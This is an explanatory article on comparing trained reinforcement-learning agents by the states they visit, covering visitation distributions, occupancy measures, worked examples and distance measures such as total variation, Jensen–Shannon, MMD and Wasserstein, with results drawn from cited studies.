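# Comparing reinforcement-learning agents by the states they visit

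## What does it mean to compare agents by the states they visit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, that returns a numerical reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Researchers usually compare two trained programs by how much reward they collect, but they can also compare where each program goes (which squares of a maze it stands on, or which postures the robot takes up) and what share of its time it spends there. Programs that collect equal reward may spend their time in quite different places.

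### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the situation. In a simple maze, the state is the agent's square. The agent chooses an action, such as moving north, and the environment changes to a new state, which is called a transition. Transitions may be random, so the model includes a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function r(s, a) sets the reward for each step.

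A policy π is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. The probability that it takes action a in state s is π(a | s). A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state. When we compare agents, we treat each one as a trained policy, fixed once learning has stopped.

In the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) distinguishes continual tasks, which could run forever, from episodic tasks, which end when the environment enters a terminal state. An episode is one run from an initial state to a terminal state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions along the way.

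The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to early rewards. If γ is below 1, it also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting also works as if the run had a 1 − γ chance of ending after every step. An agent with γ = 0.95 can then expect about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. If no step's reward exceeds 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

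The policy and the environment may both be random, so the return can vary from one episode to the next. People normally quote an agent's average return, and "return" on its own means that average.

### The visitation distribution and the occupancy measure

The visitation distribution of a policy gives the share of time that the policy spends in each state. In its discounted form, as Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, write it, the share of state s is

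d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

where t runs over the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. Each possible visit counts with the same weight γᵗ that a reward at that step would have in the return. The factor 1 − γ in front is there for bookkeeping. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares of all the states sum to 1, as the probabilities in a distribution must.

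The discount can be interpreted as random stopping, where the agent stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The chance that it stops at step t is (1 − γ)γᵗ, so d(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s when it stops. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, point out that taking one randomly timed step from each of many trajectories therefore gives independent samples from the distribution. This is wasteful because all the other steps go unused.

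The occupancy measure is the same share taken over pairs of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Papers use different terms for the same formula. Chi and colleagues write of discounted occupancy distributions, while *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses "state-action visitation distribution". Summing ρ(s, a) over all the actions in a state gives d(s). The two are also related by ρ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a | s), which means that the share of time an agent spends doing a in s is the share of time it spends in s multiplied by how often it picks a there.

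Because of that product, dividing ρ(s, a) by d(s) recovers the policy from the occupancy measure. This is why Hedayatian and Nikolaidis treat the occupancy measure as a complete description of an agent's behaviour; under standard assumptions, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. These assumptions require that the environment be fully observable and that the policy depend only on the current state. The division also fails in any state the agent never reaches, because d(s) is zero there, so two policies that differ only in such states share one occupancy measure.

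Neither distribution belongs to the policy by itself. The share of a state s′ has two parts, which one can write out as

d(s′) = (1 − γ) × μ(s′) + γ × Σ d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

with the sum running over all states s and actions a, and with μ(s′) for the probability that an episode begins in s′. The first part is time spent in s′ because the agent started there. The second is time spent there because the agent came in from somewhere else, and it contains the transition probabilities. If someone bricks up a doorway in the maze, the policy can stay exactly as it was and its visitation distribution will still change. Comparing two agents by their visits therefore requires that both run in the same environment, from the same starting conditions.

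Some occupancy measures do not discount later steps. For tasks with a fixed length of H steps, *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) also defines a measure that gives every step a weight of 1/H. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) runs each policy in a five-by-five grid maze for ten thousand episodes, counts the visits to each square, and divides by the total number of steps. Discounted and undiscounted measures can differ for the same agent. If an agent wanders briefly at the start and then settles in one place, heavy discounting makes it look more like a wanderer, because the early steps carry most of the weight.

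### The return as a weighted sum

The occupancy measure contains everything that is needed to compute the return. The average reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the probability of the pair at that step times what the pair pays. The average return J adds these up over time with weights γᵗ:

J = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a).

Nothing prevents one from doing the additions in the other order, first over time and then over pairs. The sum over time is then the occupancy measure, except for the missing factor 1 − γ, and so

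J = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) r(s, a).

Nkhumise and colleagues start their analysis from this identity. The return is the average reward per step, weighted by the occupancy measure, multiplied by the effective horizon. If the reward depends only on the state, the visitation distribution d(s) can replace ρ(s, a).

The formula no longer includes time, and it is linear, so doubling the share of a pair doubles its contribution. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the possible occupancy measures in an environment with finitely many states and actions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and finding the best policy means finding the point where the weighted sum is greatest. The occupancy measures of all policies with the same return lie on a flat slice through the solid. This slice can be large, and comparing returns does not distinguish between the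 policies on it.

### An example with two rooms

The smallest case where this matters has three states: a start state, a left room and a right room. The agent spends step 0 in the start state, then goes through one of two doors and stays in the room behind it forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always goes left is in the start state only at step 0, so that state's share is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It is in the left room from step 1 onwards, so that room's share is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. It never enters the right room. Its visitation distribution over (start, left, right) is therefore (0.1, 0.9, 0). An agent that always goes right has (0.1, 0, 0.9), and one that tosses a fair coin at the start has (0.1, 0.45, 0.45).

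Each room now gives a reward, and the start state gives none. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so each return is ten times the weighted sum of rewards.

| | Always left | Always right | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitation distribution | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) |
| Return if both rooms pay 1 per step | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Return if only the left room pays 1 per step | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

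The middle and last rows of figures show the same agents with the same visits, and only the rooms' rewards differ. When both rooms give a reward of 1, the return is ten times the share of time spent in the two rooms combined, which is the same for all three agents. When only the left room gives this reward, the return is ten times the share of time spent there, which differs as much as possible between the agents. More generally, if the left room gives a reward of x and the right room gives y, the returns of the left-going and right-going agents differ by 9 × |x − y|, which can be any value from zero upwards while their behaviour stays fixed.

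One reward function thus captures one feature of the visitation distribution. Recovering the whole distribution from returns would require a separate reward function for every state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Dividing each return by ten would then give that state's share of the visits. Recording the visits gives all these shares at once and requires no reward function.

The example also shows that two agents can have the same visitation distribution but different occupancy measures. Suppose the agent operates the doors with two buttons, which are also available inside the rooms but do nothing there. One agent presses "left" at every step, and another presses "left" once and "right" from then on. Both have the visitation distribution (0.1, 0.9, 0), but the first agent's occupancy measure puts 0.9 on the left room together with "left", while the second's puts 0.9 on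 the left room together with "right". Whether that is a real difference in behaviour depends on whether one cares about presses that have no effect.

The numbers also change with the horizon. With a discount of 0.99, the left-going agent has (0.01, 0.99, 0), so the start state has almost no weight. Counting visits without a discount over ten-step episodes happens to give the same (0.1, 0.9, 0) as the discount of 0.9.

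### Behavioural characterizations

A visitation distribution is one of several ways to represent an agent in a comparison. Kanervisto and colleagues define the general form, a behavioural characterization, as a function b that maps every policy to a point in some space of behaviours, together with a pseudo-distance d between those points. The pseudo-distance must be non-negative and the same in both directions. Ideally, it should also be larger the more differently two policies behave, though no formula can guarantee this. A pseudo-distance is weaker than a true metric because two different behaviours may be at distance zero, and the distance between two behaviours may exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The function b may be random, because in practice it is often computed from a sample of episodes.

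The definition is loose enough to allow the average return as the behavioural characterization b, with the difference in return as d. Under this choice, the left-going and right-going agents are identical whenever both rooms give the same reward. Kanervisto and colleagues compare this characterization with the other candidates in the literature, grading each on how much of an agent's behaviour it can express and how much computation it needs, not counting the computation needed to run the agents.

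| What describes the agent | Can express | Computation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Little | Low | Distinct behaviours can earn the same |
| Parameters of the policy | Little | Low | A change in them may or may not alter behaviour |
| Actions chosen in given states | Little | Low | Leaves out what the actions lead to |
| Final state of the episode | Little | Low | Suits only tasks where the end point is informative |
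| Transition probabilities between states | Much | Very high | Cost limits how many agents one can compare |
| Whole trajectories | Much | High | Episodes of unequal length are hard to match up |
| Visited states | Much | Low | Needs fresh episodes from every agent |

The grades are a matter of judgement, and they come from a paper that goes on to propose a method based on visited states. The low grade for actions is especially debatable. The argument for visited states is at least clear. They reflect the effects of an agent's actions, and they can be used to compare agents that have different sets of actions. The occupancy measure keeps more information but loses the second advantage, because a state-action pair is undefined for an agent that lacks the action.

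Engineers have often designed a description of behaviour to suit each task. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis call this a behaviour descriptor, and note that the usual choice for two-legged robots is the pattern in which the feet touch the ground, which separates walking from hopping and jumping. Designing a descriptor requires knowledge of the task, and the descriptor misses any variation that the designer did not think of.

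Bisimulation metrics, also called behavioural metrics, compare states rather than agents. They place two states close together if the states have similar rewards and lead to similar states (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021, *MICo*).

The designer of a comparison by visited states must still choose what to record as the state. In the mathematics, a state is a full description of the situation, but an agent often has less information than that. Murphy's example is a camera image of a door, which might come from many places in a building. The designer can also record something other than what the agent sees. Kanervisto and colleagues allow the stored states to be separate information, such as a robot's horizontal and vertical position in a maze, even if the robot steers by quite different signals. Two agents that follow the same corridors at different speeds will look much more alike in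 a record of positions than in one that includes velocities.

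## What differences between agents does the return miss?

Two agents can earn the same return because they solve the task in different ways, as in the example with two rooms. No further work on the returns will then tell them apart. In other cases the agents' returns do differ from one episode to the next, or after a little more training, and the averaging removes the difference. A fuller report of the returns is then enough, and nobody needs to record states. (Agents that part ways only outside the test environment are a separate problem, since no record made inside it will show the difference.)

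### Different solutions with similar returns

Trained agents, like those in constructed examples, can behave differently yet earn similar returns. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) shows two policies for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that were produced by the same training algorithm and earn similar returns. One hops with a curved gait that is sometimes faster but unstable, and the other hops upright, sometimes more slowly but very steadily. Rahn and colleagues chose this single pair as an illustration and judged the gaits by eye.

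In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a difference of this sort in simulated bodies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. Each muscle or motor accepts commands only between two limits. The policy draws its commands from a Gaussian distribution, which has no limits, so a further step squashes them into the allowed range. They measured how often the final command fell within 5% of a limit. A policy whose commands are constantly that close to a limit uses its muscles almost as on-off switches.

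He and colleagues varied the entropy bonus, a training term that rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. If the bonus measures randomness before the squashing, it widens the Gaussian and has no direct effect on its mean. If it measures randomness afterwards, it also pulls the mean towards the middle of the range, because commands that pile up against a limit are less random. (When the squashing function is the hyperbolic tangent, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the mean is −2E[tanh u], where u is the command before squashing. This is negative when the mean is positive and positive when the mean is negative.) The tasks were MyoLeg, a walking model with 80 muscles, and Dog-Stand, in which a simulated dog with 38 controls has to stand. On Dog-Stand, they also tried two direct penalties on means far from the middle, without any bonus. They trained three agents per condition.

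| Training condition | MyoLeg: return | MyoLeg: commands near a limit | Dog-Stand: return | Dog-Stand: commands near a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus measured before squashing | 13,829 | 71.4% | 470.5 | 45.6% |
| No bonus | 16,011 | 29.8% | 464.1 | 23.6% |
| Bonus measured after squashing | 15,539 | 18.8% | 594.4 | 5.3% |
| Penalty on the squashed mean | – | – | 483.9 | 0.2% |
| Penalty on the unsquashed mean | – | – | 465.1 | 2.5% |

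Four of the five dog conditions have returns within 20 points of each other. The standard deviations between agents are about 40 to 70 points, so we can't distinguish these four by return. However, the share of their commands near a limit ranges from 0.2% to almost 46%, with standard deviations below 2 percentage points. Movement over time also differs. With the bonus measured before squashing, the dog's commands jumped straight from one limit to the opposite one 4.7 times a second, compared with 0.8 times without a bonus.

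The ranking of the methods by return also differs between tasks. Training without a bonus gave the best return on MyoLeg for every seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices), while the bonus measured after squashing gave the best return on Dog-Stand. When the three bonus conditions were ranked by how many of their commands were near a limit, the order was the same on both tasks, for every seed, and at every margin from 1% to 10%. Someone who chose a method by its return would therefore unintentionally get a different style of control on each task.

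These results come from one algorithm and three seeds, and the dogs were far from mastering their task, so stronger training might produce different results. The difference also concerns the actions the agents choose more than the states they visit. He and colleagues fed the same pooled states to all the dog policies, and the ranking held in all 18 comparisons. The results are good evidence against relying on the return alone, but they do not show that a record of visited states would do better.

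The table also does not show that the MyoLeg agents trained with the bonus before squashing had come to depend on the randomness in their actions to walk. When He and colleagues removed that randomness by always executing the mean command, these agents' return fell from 13,829 to 899, while the return of agents trained without a bonus fell from 16,011 to 9,154.

### Spread between episodes and between training runs

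In an early study, *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games, using three algorithms with ten seeds each, and then had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q\*bert, the agents from one algorithm averaged 2,425 points, but their scores fell into two clusters, and scores near the average were among the least common. The other two algorithms showed no such pattern on Q\*bert, so the game itself was probably not the cause. On Breakout, one set of agents averaged 209 points with a standard error of 3, although their scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The standard error measures uncertainty in the average, so it shrinks as the number of games grows, even when scores vary widely.

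Pooling the scores can also mislead. On Q\*bert, individual agents were erratic, and a single agent's scores fell into both clusters. But on Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all ten agents.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, illustrate the practical side with an imaginary kitchen robot. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the rest of the time, while another always cooks a decent one. The average return is the same, and most people would prefer the second robot. Flageat and colleagues measured the spread of a policy's returns by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their own median. They then scored each policy by

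average return − α × MAD,

where the user chooses α according to how much consistency matters. With α at zero this is the ordinary average.

Flageat and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, running each trained policy 256 times and repeating the training with ten seeds. On the four-legged Ant with noise in its actions, the algorithm SAC (soft actor-critic) averaged a return of 6,752 with a MAD of 119, while a method that explicitly trained for consistent returns averaged 4,790 with a MAD of 0.55. SAC has the higher average, but the other method ranks first at α = 2,000, the weight they used for this robot. From their figures, an α of about 17 would have been enough to put it first. When the only noise was in the starting position and the environment's own dynamics, SAC averaged 7,269 with a MAD of 1.7, and the other method averaged 5,156 with a MAD of 0.11. The other method again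 ranks first at α = 2,000, but reversing the ranking now requires an α of about 1,300, and few users would give up a quarter of the return to remove such a small spread.

The MAD can miss occasional failures. In the kitchen example, if all the superb breakfasts earn the same return, more than half of the returns equal the median, so the MAD is zero and the robot that burns the eggs counts as perfectly consistent. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because it is robust to a few outliers, but in a safety setting the outliers may be what matters. The standard deviation would reflect the burnt eggs. They also report this measure, and it gave similar trends in their experiments.

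Even the full distribution of returns can miss differences in behavior. The kitchen robot might always fetch the ingredients successfully but take a different route each morning, which would make it hard to share a kitchen with. Flageat and colleagues therefore also compared episodes of the same policy by how long each foot of a legged robot touched the ground, and separately by the states the robot visited.

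More recent work still finds a large spread between whole training runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over all training episodes, so the score reflects both how fast an agent learned and how good it became. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a Gaussian, which an average and a standard deviation summarize well. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and all of these were more than one standard deviation from the average.

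Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns across runs, as a share of the task's full range of returns. Averaged over 21 tasks on which all the methods they compared had at least some success, this gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model of the environment. In their experiments with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, it never exceeded 5%. Wide variation in returns is therefore still normal in 2026, but it does not show how much the runs differ in behaviour. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies that difference.

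### How easily a small update breaks a policy

A trained policy is a neural network with many thousands of numerical parameters, which further training keeps changing. Rahn and colleagues tested how much the return depends on their exact values. They took a checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training), applied one ordinary training update computed from a random batch of data, ran the new policy for 1,000 steps, and recorded its return. They did this 1,000 times from the same checkpoint, with a new random batch each time. The policies and the simulated robots were deterministic and every run began from the same state, so all the variation in return came from the updates.

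They did this for 600 checkpoints, ten from each of 20 training runs per algorithm. The algorithms were PPO, SAC and TD3, which trains deterministic policies. For each checkpoint they calculated the share of updates after which the return dropped below half of its most common value. Among checkpoints with similar average returns, this share ranged from almost zero to roughly one in ten.

Rahn and colleagues selected ten failure-prone TD3 policies for each robot. For each policy, they picked one normal run and one failed run from its updates, and compared the reward the two had accumulated at each moment. In nearly all the pairs, both runs collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the robot in the failed run made a sudden misstep. The two-legged walker fell over, which ended the episode. The half-cheetah, whose episodes do not end early, got stuck in a position that earned little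 reward, though it sometimes recovered. The failing policies were not worse at walking in general, since they had much the same gait as the successful ones until just before they failed.

A record of the agent's behaviour may show only part of what makes a policy fragile. In the hopper example, the unstable gait was the one prone to failure. In another experiment, Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy the actions of TD3 policies and then measured how often single updates broke the copies. On the walker, the average returns of copies and originals were closely correlated (0.97), but their failure rates were not (0.22). On the half-cheetah, both correlations were about 0.98 or higher. Fragility seems to depend on where the policy lies in parameter space as well as on how the agent moves, so a comparison of visited states could miss it too.

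A later paper, *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026), trains for this kind of stability by modifying PPO to steer away from situations in which it predicts extreme returns. On the walker, the modification reduced the standard deviation of returns after a single update from 799 to 196, while the ordinary returns stayed comparable. But on the half-cheetah, it raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413.

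Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, connect an agent's stability under parameter changes with its stability under disturbances to its actions. In their navigation example, ordinary PPO learned the shortest path, which runs so close to two obstacles that a slight deviation could cause a collision. A version trained to tolerate changes in its parameters stayed farther from the obstacles. A record of the agents' positions would show this difference.

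### The case for using returns

The return remains the natural measure of success, because the designer writes the reward to express what the agent should achieve and the return adds up the reward the agent earns. Neither a large nor a small behavioural distance is good in itself. Flageat and colleagues note that "larger is better" has no meaning for descriptions of behaviour. If every training run produced a policy that does the same thing in every state, the distance between runs would be zero, but the policies might all be useless. For this reason, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* always pairs consistency with a second criterion such as the return.

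The return measures what the reward code computes, which may differ from what the designer intended. The MyoLeg task's reward includes a term for matching the joint velocities of a recorded human walk, but a quirk in the code keeps this term at its maximum, so matching the velocities earns nothing extra. He et al. disclose this, and it does not affect their comparisons because all the agents had the same reward.

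Returns are also easy to collect. The environment already supplies the rewards, each episode yields a single number to store, and nobody has to decide what counts as a state or how to compare two sets of states. Clary and colleagues point out that running a trained agent for more episodes takes far less computation than training more agents, so there is little excuse for reporting only an average.

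Finally, researchers can use returns to compare methods that have nothing else in common. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two algorithms for Atari games, DQN and its successor Rainbow, 100 times on each of five games. Averaged over the games, the median run scored 23 for DQN and 57 for Rainbow on a scale from 0 to 100. Rainbow's 5th percentile was 49 and DQN's 95th percentile was 28, so even a poor Rainbow run typically beat a good DQN run. A behavioural distance could have shown that the two play differently, but not which plays better. However, such a scale can depend on which agents the experiments include. Some control tasks have returns between 0 and 1,000 by design, but for others Tanaka and Mahmood had to set the scale using the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments.

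### When a small change in behaviour moves the return a long way

The return can also exaggerate a difference. This is common when the reward is sparse, meaning only a few states give any reward. Suppose a corridor has ten squares, only the last square gives a reward of 1, and an episode lasts ten steps. One agent spends one step on each square. A second agent does the same for nine steps but stays on the ninth square for the tenth. The two agents are in the same place for nine of the ten steps, but their returns are 1 and 0. A third agent that never leaves the first square also gets a return of 0, the same as the agent that stopped one square short of the reward.

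Sharp thresholds have a similar effect even where reward is easy to find. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, study agents that bid in repeated auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If an item is worth 10 to the agent and the rival bids 5, a bid of 5.01 wins and gains 4.99, while a bid of 4.99 loses and gains nothing. The best bids are therefore just above the worthless ones, and a single update can move a policy from one to the other. In one set of experiments, all three agents began with winning bids and improved, then dropped to almost zero return for the rest of training. Kumar and colleagues distinguish this from the usual problem with sparse rewards, where the agent never finds the reward.

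Frequent rewards do not prevent such jumps either. The walker in Rahn and colleagues' experiments earns reward at every step, but a fall ends the episode, so the walker loses all the reward it would have earned afterward. The size of the loss depends mostly on when the fall happens. At a steady rate of reward, a walker that falls at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode loses nine times as much reward as one that falls at step 900.

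## How is the distance between two visitation distributions defined?

The two corridor agents whose returns were 1 and 0 were in the same place for nine steps out of ten, so a useful behavioural distance between them should be small. Let p(s) be the share of time the first agent spends in state s, and q(s) the second agent's share. The simplest formulas compare the two shares one state at a time. Others also account for how far apart the states are. All of them apply equally to occupancy measures, with state-action pairs in place of states.

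### Comparing the shares state by state

The total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|.

If one agent spends more time than the other in some states, it must spend less time in others, so the sum counts the difference twice, and the ½ corrects for this. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for agents that have no state in common. The two corridor agents are 0.1 apart. In the example with two rooms, the left-going agent has the distribution (0.1, 0.9, 0) and the right-going agent has (0.1, 0, 0.9), so they are 0.9 apart.

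Suppose an observer knows both distributions, receives one state from an agent picked by a coin toss, and has to guess which agent visited it. The best possible guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 95% for the rooms and 55% for the corridor.

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the shares:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)).

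The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence, on average, a state visited by the first agent gives that it came from that agent and not the other. It is a poor behavioural distance because it is often infinite and depends on the order of the agents. It is infinite whenever the first agent visits a state that the second never visits, because only the first agent could have produced that state. In the two-room example, the agent that tosses a coin has the distribution (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). The divergence from the left-going agent to the coin-tosser is 0.9 × log 2, or about 0.62. In the other direction it is infinite, because the coin-tosser sometimes enters the right room and the left-going agent never does.

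Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Plans are Better than One*, wanted a measure of the difference between occupancy measures that was symmetric and bounded. They chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

The average is positive at every state that either agent visits, so neither term can be infinite. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.9 for the left-going and right-going agents, and 0.28 for the left-going agent and the coin-tosser. The total variation distance between the latter two is 0.45.

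These three formulas treat states as labels, so renaming the states in the same way for both agents does not change the results. This is convenient when nobody knows which states are similar. But if two agents visit no states in common, all three formulas give their maximum value, regardless of how similar their states are.

### Taking account of how far apart the states are

The 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. A transport plan Γ lists how much probability moves from each state s to each state s′. The amounts that leave s must add up to p(s), and the amounts that arrive at s′ must add up to q(s′). The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

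W(p, q) = min over Γ of Σ Γ(s, s′) d(s, s′),

where d(s, s′), the ground metric, is the distance between two individual states. With finitely many states, finding the cheapest plan is a linear programming problem. If a state is a single number, no search is necessary, because W is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

For the corridor agents, the optimal plan moves a probability of 0.1 by one square, so the Wasserstein distance W is 0.1 squares. For the left-going and right-going agents, W is 0.9 times the distance between the rooms. The example does not give that distance, so W can't be calculated without choosing one.

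Total variation equals the Wasserstein distance when every two different states are 1 apart. Otherwise, the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation times the smallest distance between two different states, and at most the total variation times the largest. These limits can be far apart, so the two measures may rank pairs of agents in opposite orders. If two agents differ only in that one spends 1% of its time at a spot 1,000 squares away, their total variation distance is 0.01 and their Wasserstein distance is 10 squares. Two other agents that stand still on neighbouring squares have a total variation distance of 1 and a Wasserstein distance of one square.

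Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(s, s′), a function that scores how similar two states are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d(s, s′)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is

MMD²(p, q) = E k(s, s̃) + E k(s′, s̃′) − 2 E k(s, s′),

where E stands for an average, s and s̃ are independent draws from p, and s′ and s̃′ are independent draws from q. The first two terms measure how similar each agent's states are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are to the other agent's states. If all three averages are equal, the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, this happens only when the two distributions are the same.

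### Three agents in parallel corridors

Suppose three agents stay in parallel corridors at heights 0, 1 and 10, and the record contains only their height. Each visitation distribution is then a single point. The formulas give these values for the three pairs, with a kernel width of 1:

| Heights compared | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | Squared MMD | 1-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
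| 0 and 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 2.00 | 9 |
| 0 and 10 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 2.00 | 10 |

Total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon each give the same value for all three pairs. The Wasserstein distance is the difference in height, d. The squared MMD is 2 − 2 exp(−d²/2), which nearly reaches its limit of 2 long before d is 9, so it is smaller for the nearby pair but almost the same for the other two.

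With a wider kernel, of width 10, the three values are 0.01, 0.67 and 0.79. The two distant pairs now have different values, but the agents at heights 0 and 1 look almost identical. MMD works best for differences about as large as the kernel width, so choosing the width requires knowing roughly how large the interesting differences are.

(If the record also contained the position along the corridor, and all three agents had the same distribution of positions, the Wasserstein distances would stay the same. The squared MMD would shrink by the same factor for every pair.)

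Whether the Wasserstein values are better depends on the purpose. An agent at height 1 behaves almost like one at height 0 if the corridors are lanes on a wide floor. But if the corridor at height 1 is a railway line, the difference between these two agents may be the most important one, and total variation at least does not understate it.

In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods based on Wasserstein distances, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend these distances in specific cases, when distributions barely overlap, which is common early in training, or when the space has a meaningful geometry. When two distributions already overlap well, KL and Jensen–Shannon are often informative enough and take less computation.

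### Five paths across a grid

In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) use a five-by-five grid to argue for a ground metric. They draw five of the shortest paths an agent can take from the top left corner to the bottom right. Paths 1 and 2 both run along the diagonal, while path 3 runs along the edge of the grid, so a person looking at the drawing would see path 1 as similar to path 2 but not to path 3.

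They calculated several measures for these two pairs:

| Measure | Computed from | Paths 1 and 2 | Paths 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | the drawing | small | large |
| KL divergence | actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence over whole trajectories | actions | log 2 | log 2 |
| Share of steps at which the policies disagree | actions | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Euclidean norm of the difference in actions | actions | √7 (2.6) | 1 |
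| Euclidean norm of the difference in positions | states | 2√2 (2.8) | 2√6 (4.9) |
| Wasserstein distance | states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Two of the action-based measures give the same value for both pairs, and the other two rank the pairs in the wrong order. Among the cells that matter, the policies for paths 1 and 3 disagree only in the starting cell, but the different first move leads them along different routes. The state-based measures in the last two rows rank the pairs as a person would.

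The Wasserstein figures here are totals over the seven cells between start and finish. Dividing them by seven gives the distances as defined above, about 0.8 and 1.6 cells.

Fu and colleagues use paths 3, 4 and 5 to argue against state-based measures that have no ground metric. Between start and finish, path 3 has no cells in common with path 4 or path 5. Over those cells, the total variation distance is therefore 1 for both pairs, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both. But a person would say that path 5 is further from path 3 than path 4 is, because paths 3 and 4 both stay near the upper edge and path 5 doesn't. A formula that compares shares of visits cell by cell cannot reflect this difference.

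The argument is sound for total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon, since it follows from their definitions. But Fu and colleagues also say that MMD ignores the distance between states, which is too sweeping. A Gaussian kernel depends on that distance, so MMD can rank disjoint paths as long as the gaps between them are not much wider than the kernel. The human judgements in the table are the researchers' own intuitions about a drawing they designed to make the point. The example shows that measures can disagree with intuition, but not how often they do for trained agents.

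### What the ground metric decides

The Wasserstein distance depends on the ground metric, so arbitrary choices in the metric, such as its units, affect the result. Suppose a record contains a robot's position in metres and the angle of one joint in degrees, and the ground metric is Euclidean distance. Robot B stands 2 metres from robot A with its joint at the same angle. Robot C stands where A does, with its joint bent 10 degrees further. The distance from A is then 2 for B and 10 for C. Recording the angle in radians instead reduces C's distance to 0.17, so B is now farther from A than C is, although the robots' behaviour is unchanged.

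Zhu and colleagues therefore advise rescaling the features so that none dominates. Rescaling removes the effect of the units, but it is still a choice about how much each feature matters. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, for example, gives a joint that barely moves as much influence as the robot's position. And if the standard deviations are computed from the agents being compared, adding another agent can change the distance between two existing ones.

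Irrelevant features can also distort the distance. Suppose each recorded state includes the brightness of a flickering light. If the light flickers the same way regardless of which agent is running or where it is, it does not affect the exact Wasserstein distance under a Euclidean metric, because the optimal transport plan can match states with the same brightness. Such matches are rare in a limited sample, so the light does affect the estimate. If the agents can switch the light on and off, and one happens to leave it on, the exact distance between them grows too.

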